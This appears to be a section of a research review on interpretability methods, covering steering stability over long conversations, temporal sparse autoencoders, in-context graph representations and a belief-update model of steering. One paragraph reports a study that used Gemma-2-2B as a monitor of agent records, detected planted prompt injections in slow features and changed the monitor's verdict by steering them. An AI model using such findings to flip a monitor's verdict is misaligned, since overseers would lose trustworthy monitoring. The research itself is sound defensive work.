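When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies tended to end in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. To measure how distinct these regions were, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of the model's own final replies. All the scores were above 1, which they treat as evidence of separation, but no score can be below 1, because the numerator equals the spread of both groups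 plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models with identical final replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The plotted paths, which start together and then separate, are better evidence, as are repeated debates that ended in similar places with other random seeds or without assigned sides.

When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself, but the models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, and they began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku often does. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but it appears in only one of the 17 pairs. These results are evidence that habits of speech spread between models, but they don't show whether a direction inside any of the models changed its meaning.

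### A steering direction that kept working

The best evidence of stability comes from Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They steered Qwen3-8B towards concepts such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation by adding one fixed direction to its activations throughout a conversation. They computed this direction by subtracting the average activation over many concepts from the average for the chosen concept. They then removed the parts that varied more with other concepts than with the chosen one, aiming to filter out accidental features of the examples, such as writing style.

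They ran 30 conversations of 20 turns for each method, covering five concepts. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and was reasonably fluent. The table compares the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three. The older method subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it.

| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
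|---|---|---|---|
| New direction | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Older method | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

The older method's joint score fell from 36% to 10% because the text became repetitive, but it produced the concept as often at the end as at the beginning. The new direction also lost some fluency, while its effect on the topic grew slightly. Neither result is a sign that the direction's meaning changed.

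However, the test was easier than the chakra conversation. The user's follow-up questions never gave the model a reason to drop the concept, and each steered reply added more text about it to the context. By the last turn, the model might have kept writing about islands without any steering. Turning the steering off halfway through some conversations, or starting it only at turn 15 in others, would separate the effect of the direction from that of the accumulated text.

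The results are compatible with Gemma's reversed steering, because one kind of direction affects the topic and the other affects whether the model affirms a claim. A model can mention islands in almost any role, but whether it should affirm a claim about chakras depends on the role it is playing. This suggests that directions for topics will be more stable than directions for truth or agreement. Researchers could test this by steering one model with both kinds of direction at the same points in the same conversations, including some in which the chatbot changes roles.

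## Methods that read activations as a sequence

A probe or an SAE reads only one activation at a time, even when a researcher applies it at every turn of a conversation. It doesn't use the earlier activations, although they are part of the full snapshot. Several recent methods read many activations from the same text together, much as a crosscoder reads several checkpoints together. Their developers think that some of what a model represents is visible only in how its activations change along the text or relate to one another.

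### The assumption inside a sparse autoencoder

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that standard SAEs make an assumption about time that doesn't fit language. Training an SAE on a text minimises

L = Σ_t (‖h_t − ĥ_t‖² + λ R(f_t))

where h_t is the activation at token t, ĥ_t is its reconstruction, f_t is the list of feature coefficients, and R is a penalty, such as the sum of the coefficients. Minimising L is the same as maximising e^(−L). The exponential of a sum is a product, so e^(−L) splits into separate factors for each token. In Bayesian terms, the factors from the reconstruction error measure how well the coefficients fit the data, and those from the penalty act as a prior, which gives the probability of the coefficients before anyone looks at the data:

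P(f_1, …, f_T) ∝ Π_t e^(−λR(f_t))

The prior is a product of identical factors, so it treats the features at different tokens as independent and doesn't favour continuing with the same topic. For example, if a cooking feature has a coefficient of 2 at two successive tokens, the penalty is 4λ. It would also be 4λ if the second token instead had an unrelated tax feature with a coefficient of 2.

Data can outweigh an SAE's prior, so the SAE will use its cooking feature throughout a recipe if every token's activation has a cooking direction. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that standard SAE features do persist in this way. Even 512 tokens after a feature was active, activations lay further along its direction than average. The effect disappeared much sooner in text spliced together from unrelated sentences.

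The prior also assumes that the number of active features follows the same distribution at every position. A TopK SAE is the strictest case, since it uses exactly K features for every token. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so it can use more features for activations that require them.

### How much of an activation comes from the context

To test whether later tokens need more features, Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. They took activations from the same position in many texts, scaled them to length 1, and computed

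dimension(t) = 1 / average of (x · x′)²

where x and x′ come from different texts. If the activations pointed equally often along ten perpendicular directions, two texts would share a direction a tenth of the time. The average would be 0.1 and the dimension 10. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the dimension grew steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

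They interpret the growth as an increase in the number of concepts needed to explain an activation. That doesn't follow, because each activation in the example with ten directions needs only one feature. The dimension might grow simply because texts begin in similar ways and then diverge.

Their other main measurement is more persuasive. They projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it, and the activations at 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would account for only about 22%. However, the calculation uses the current activation to fit the combination of earlier ones, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how accurately earlier activations predict the current one.

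### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose a method that separates what an activation shares with its context from what is new. For each token, Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA) works as follows:

1. An attention layer compares the current activation with all the earlier ones and gives each earlier one a weight. The weights add up to one.
2. The weighted average of the earlier activations, after a learned transformation, is the predictable part p_t.
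3. An SAE encodes the remainder, h_t − p_t, with a few features. This gives the novel part n_t.
4. Training adjusts both parts together so that p_t + n_t is close to h_t.

The independence prior now applies only to the novel part, so a topic can continue without using up the SAE's few features.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is positive for cooking and negative for football, and the second depends on the current word. The earlier activations are (−4, 0), from a football report, followed by (4, 1) and (4, −1), from a recipe. The current activation is (5, 2). If attention gives the earlier activations weights of 0, ½ and ½, the predictable part is (4, 0) and the remainder is (1, 2). An SAE that has one feature for each axis, but can use only one at a time, keeps the 2 from the remainder. Adding back the predictable part gives a reconstruction of (4, 2), with a squared error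 of 1. A standard SAE with the same limit would keep the 5 from the current activation. Its reconstruction would be (5, 0), which has a squared error of 4 and loses everything specific to the current word.

The name "predictable" is slightly misleading. If the text suddenly returned to football and the current activation were (−5, 2), attention could put all its weight on (−4, 0). The topic would then count as predictable, even though someone who had read only the earlier words would have expected more cooking.

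### What the method costs

TFA explained 73%, 79% and 75% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations on stories, web text and code, respectively. The best standard SAE, BatchTopK, explained 72%, 79% and 75%. A version of TFA with only the predictable part explained 29% to 40%. In the full version, the predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance on its own. Much of the predictable part therefore seems to be a large component that changes little from token to token.

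Luo and colleagues obtained worse results when they trained TFA themselves. In Gemma-2-2B, TFA explained 62% of the variance and BatchTopK explained 73%. In Pythia-160M, the figures were 91% and 94%. Luo and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and how they trained it may explain part of the gap. Lubana and colleagues say they did little tuning, and that in some runs the novel part suddenly came to dominate, though this rarely happened with Gemma.

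TFA is also much larger, because its attention layer adds about a billion weights to an SAE of 25 or 75 million. Its novel part uses about 20 features per token, but its full code for Gemma has nearly 3,700 non-zero coefficients, too many to inspect one by one. These coefficients vary together, though, and Lubana and colleagues estimate that the predictable codes within a text vary along only 20 to 30 independent directions.

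### Stories, garden paths and dialogue

In the story test, GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and marked where each event began. TFA's predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events. Codes from standard SAEs showed little similarity in either case and tended to group tokens by word, for example by putting every "and" together.

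The researchers also split the activations from other stories into slowly and quickly changing parts, and compared each part with the codes using CKA.

| Code | Similarity to the slow part | Similarity to the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| TFA, predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| TFA, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |

TFA clearly separates slow changes from fast ones, but any average over earlier tokens changes slowly, because neighbouring tokens average over nearly the same text. The researchers compared TFA with SAEs that process one token at a time. A running average of an SAE's features would have been a fairer comparison. The story results are less likely to come from averaging alone, since a plain running average would blur the boundaries between events.

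Garden-path sentences first lead readers to the wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", "the old man" looks like a noun phrase until readers reach "the boat" and realize that "man" is the verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers compared the average codes for the subject, verb and object. The similarities between TFA's predictable codes were almost the same in both kinds of sentence, while those between SAE codes changed considerably. In the examples shown, clustering the predictable codes also grouped the words according to the correct reading.

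Lubana and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusion that the predictable codes capture the structure needed to resolve the ambiguity. A code that ignored grammar could produce the same similarities in both kinds of sentence. Information flows only forwards, so the activation at "man" cannot reflect "the boat". The code for "the boat" may resemble the code for "man" simply because it averages over earlier words, including "man".

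To test dialogue, the researchers used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations with the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. In two-dimensional plots, only TFA's predictable codes cleanly separated the user's text from the assistant's, and each conversation followed a smooth path. Paths from the other codes were more than ten times as winding. Few of these excerpts went beyond one turn, so the test doesn't show whether TFA would help with the long conversations in which probes for factual answers reversed.

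### Giving each feature its own memory

Other methods keep more of the ordinary SAE. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves a group of features for high-level information and trains them to have similar values at adjacent tokens. The researcher has to choose the size of this group in advance.

Luo and colleagues instead let training set a separate rate of decay for each feature. In their Persistent SAE, each feature has a running state

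s_t = λ s_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

where a_t is the feature's activation at the current token and λ is between 0 and 1. The decoder reconstructs the network's activation from these states. If a feature is active once with a strength of 10 and λ is 0.9, its state rises to 1 and is still about 0.35 ten tokens later. With λ at 0.13, the state jumps to 8.7, then falls to 1.1 and 0.15.

Most features were fast. The median λ was about 0.13 in Pythia-160M and 0.34 in Pythia-12B. Reconstruction was about as good as with standard SAEs, and the method added only 16,384 numbers, one per feature. The slowest features responded to sustained topics such as cosmology, and the fastest to specific strings such as "U.S. Pat. No."

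Most of the information about topic seems to come from the memory. In one passage that joined sentences from four academic subjects, the slow features' states were more similar within a subject than across subjects, with a gap of 0.57, compared with 0.03 for the same features' activations before averaging. This again raises the question of whether a running average of an ordinary SAE's features would be enough. Luo and colleagues tried adding one to an already trained SAE and report that learning the features and their rates together worked better.

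They also tested the method on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. They used Gemma-2-2B as a monitor to read records of agents at work. The injection remained detectable in the slow features well after the planted text ended, and steering with these features changed the monitor's verdict. The longest fixed gap they tested was 350 tokens, which is short compared with many real agent sessions.

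### Words that rearrange to match a graph

Some structure exists only in the relations between activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited, with no explanation. The model had to predict a grid neighbour of the last word in the list.

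For each word, the researchers averaged the activations from its occurrences in the last 50 tokens. As the list grew longer, these averages rearranged themselves until a two-dimensional plot of them looked like the grid. To measure the fit without relying on plots, the researchers added up the squared distances between neighbouring words:

E = Σ_{i,j} A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. E would also be zero if all the words had the same activation, but rescaling the activations to rule this out gave similar, though noisier, results.

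The new arrangement doesn't always replace the old one. When researchers put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the usual order still dominated the model's activations. The scrambled ring appeared in weaker directions, but the model still learned to follow it. A probe limited to the strongest directions would have missed the scrambled ring that the context had added.

Researchers disagree about whether the model infers the whole graph. According to *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026), a post by Arditi argues that induction heads explain the result by copying pairs of words that have already appeared together. The geometry could also come from a head that adds a little of the previous word's vector to each word's vector. The average vector for "apple" would then contain a little of each neighbour's vector. This would bring the averages for neighbouring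 words closer together without the model representing the whole grid.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same words, and found both shapes in perpendicular directions of Llama's activations. They then inserted the last token's activation from a grid context into a ring context. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for the grid, even for pairs of words that had never been neighbours in the ring context. They conclude that the model both copies and infers structure. But those word pairs could have been neighbours in the grid context, so the inserted activation may have carried the results of copying there. Their measure of fit also got slightly worse with more context, rising from 0.785 to 0.828 (lower is better).

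A model may have the right geometry but be unable to use it for another purpose. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) raises this problem. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues that examples help, using a task where the model must move two steps to the right on the graph.

Lubana and colleagues repeated the graph task with a three-by-three grid. TFA's predictable codes showed the grid clearly, while SAE codes showed only part of it. For four of the nine words, replacing one word's predictable code with another's changed the next prediction in the way the grid implies. No SAE code had this effect, but TFA's novel code did for two of those four words. This is the most direct evidence that the model uses something in the predictable codes, although the replacement failed for the other five words.

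### Context as evidence and steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the effect of context without following individual activations. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, such as whether or not it should answer as a particular character. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds is the sum of a term for the prior and a term for the evidence. Examples in the context supply evidence, and steering shifts the prior:

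log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial leaning, m is the steering strength, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and N is the number of examples. γ measures how persuasive the examples are, and α reduces the effect of later ones. The probability of answering in character is σ(log odds).

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence grows as the square root of N.

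| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Reaching even odds takes 36 examples without steering and 16 with it. Near even odds, a modest change in the context or the steering can change the model's usual answer.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to yes/no questions about five sets of attitudes, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They gave the model up to 128 examples. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. This result supports the claim that the two effects add up on the scale of log odds, but not that the network carries out Bayesian inference, since other mechanisms could also make the effects add up.

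The tests were also favourable to the formula because every example supported the same character, so the order of the examples and conflicts between them hardly mattered. The formula describes average behaviour and breaks down under strong steering, and in one other model steering had no clear effect. It also assumes that *a* has the same value in every context. In Gemma's conversation about chakras, adding the same vector came to have the opposite effect, so *a* would have had to change sign.

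### When one activation is enough

| Method | What it reads | What it assumes stays fixed | What it can add to a single activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | One activation | Features and sparsity prior | Nothing from other tokens |
| TFA | The current and all earlier activations | Features and the rule for attention | Which part the activation shares with its context |
| Persistent SAE | Current activation and stored feature states | Each feature's rate of decay | How active a feature has recently been |
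| Graph analysis | Average activations for many words | Which words are neighbours | How the words are arranged |
| Belief-update model | Number of examples, steering strength and answers | Effects of examples and steering | When more examples will change the answer |

A defender of single-activation methods can reply that the network has already processed the context, so the current activation summarizes it. For predicting the next token, the final vector at the last position is a complete summary.

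An experiment by Luo and colleagues gives some evidence that the reply also holds in middle layers. They let a standard SAE's features from an earlier token help reconstruct the current activation, which removed less than 1% of the remaining error. However, each feature could contribute only along its own direction, and only from one earlier token at a time. The experiment also could not detect information missing from the current activation, because it measured how well the SAE could describe what that activation contains.

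A transformer can leave information at earlier tokens and retrieve it later. For example, an induction head can retrieve "Street" from an earlier "Marlow Street", so the activations in between need not contain "Street". Similarly, the activation at "apple" may reflect the word's neighbours on the grid, but Park and colleagues needed the activations of all 16 words to see the whole arrangement.

Whether the current activation summarizes the earlier ones well enough depends on what the researcher wants to know. It probably encodes the current topic, because the topic affects almost every prediction, but it may not encode a planted instruction that the model will follow only later. Researchers could check each property by training one probe on the current activation and another on both the current and earlier activations. If the second probe does no better on new conversations, they can use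 the simpler one.
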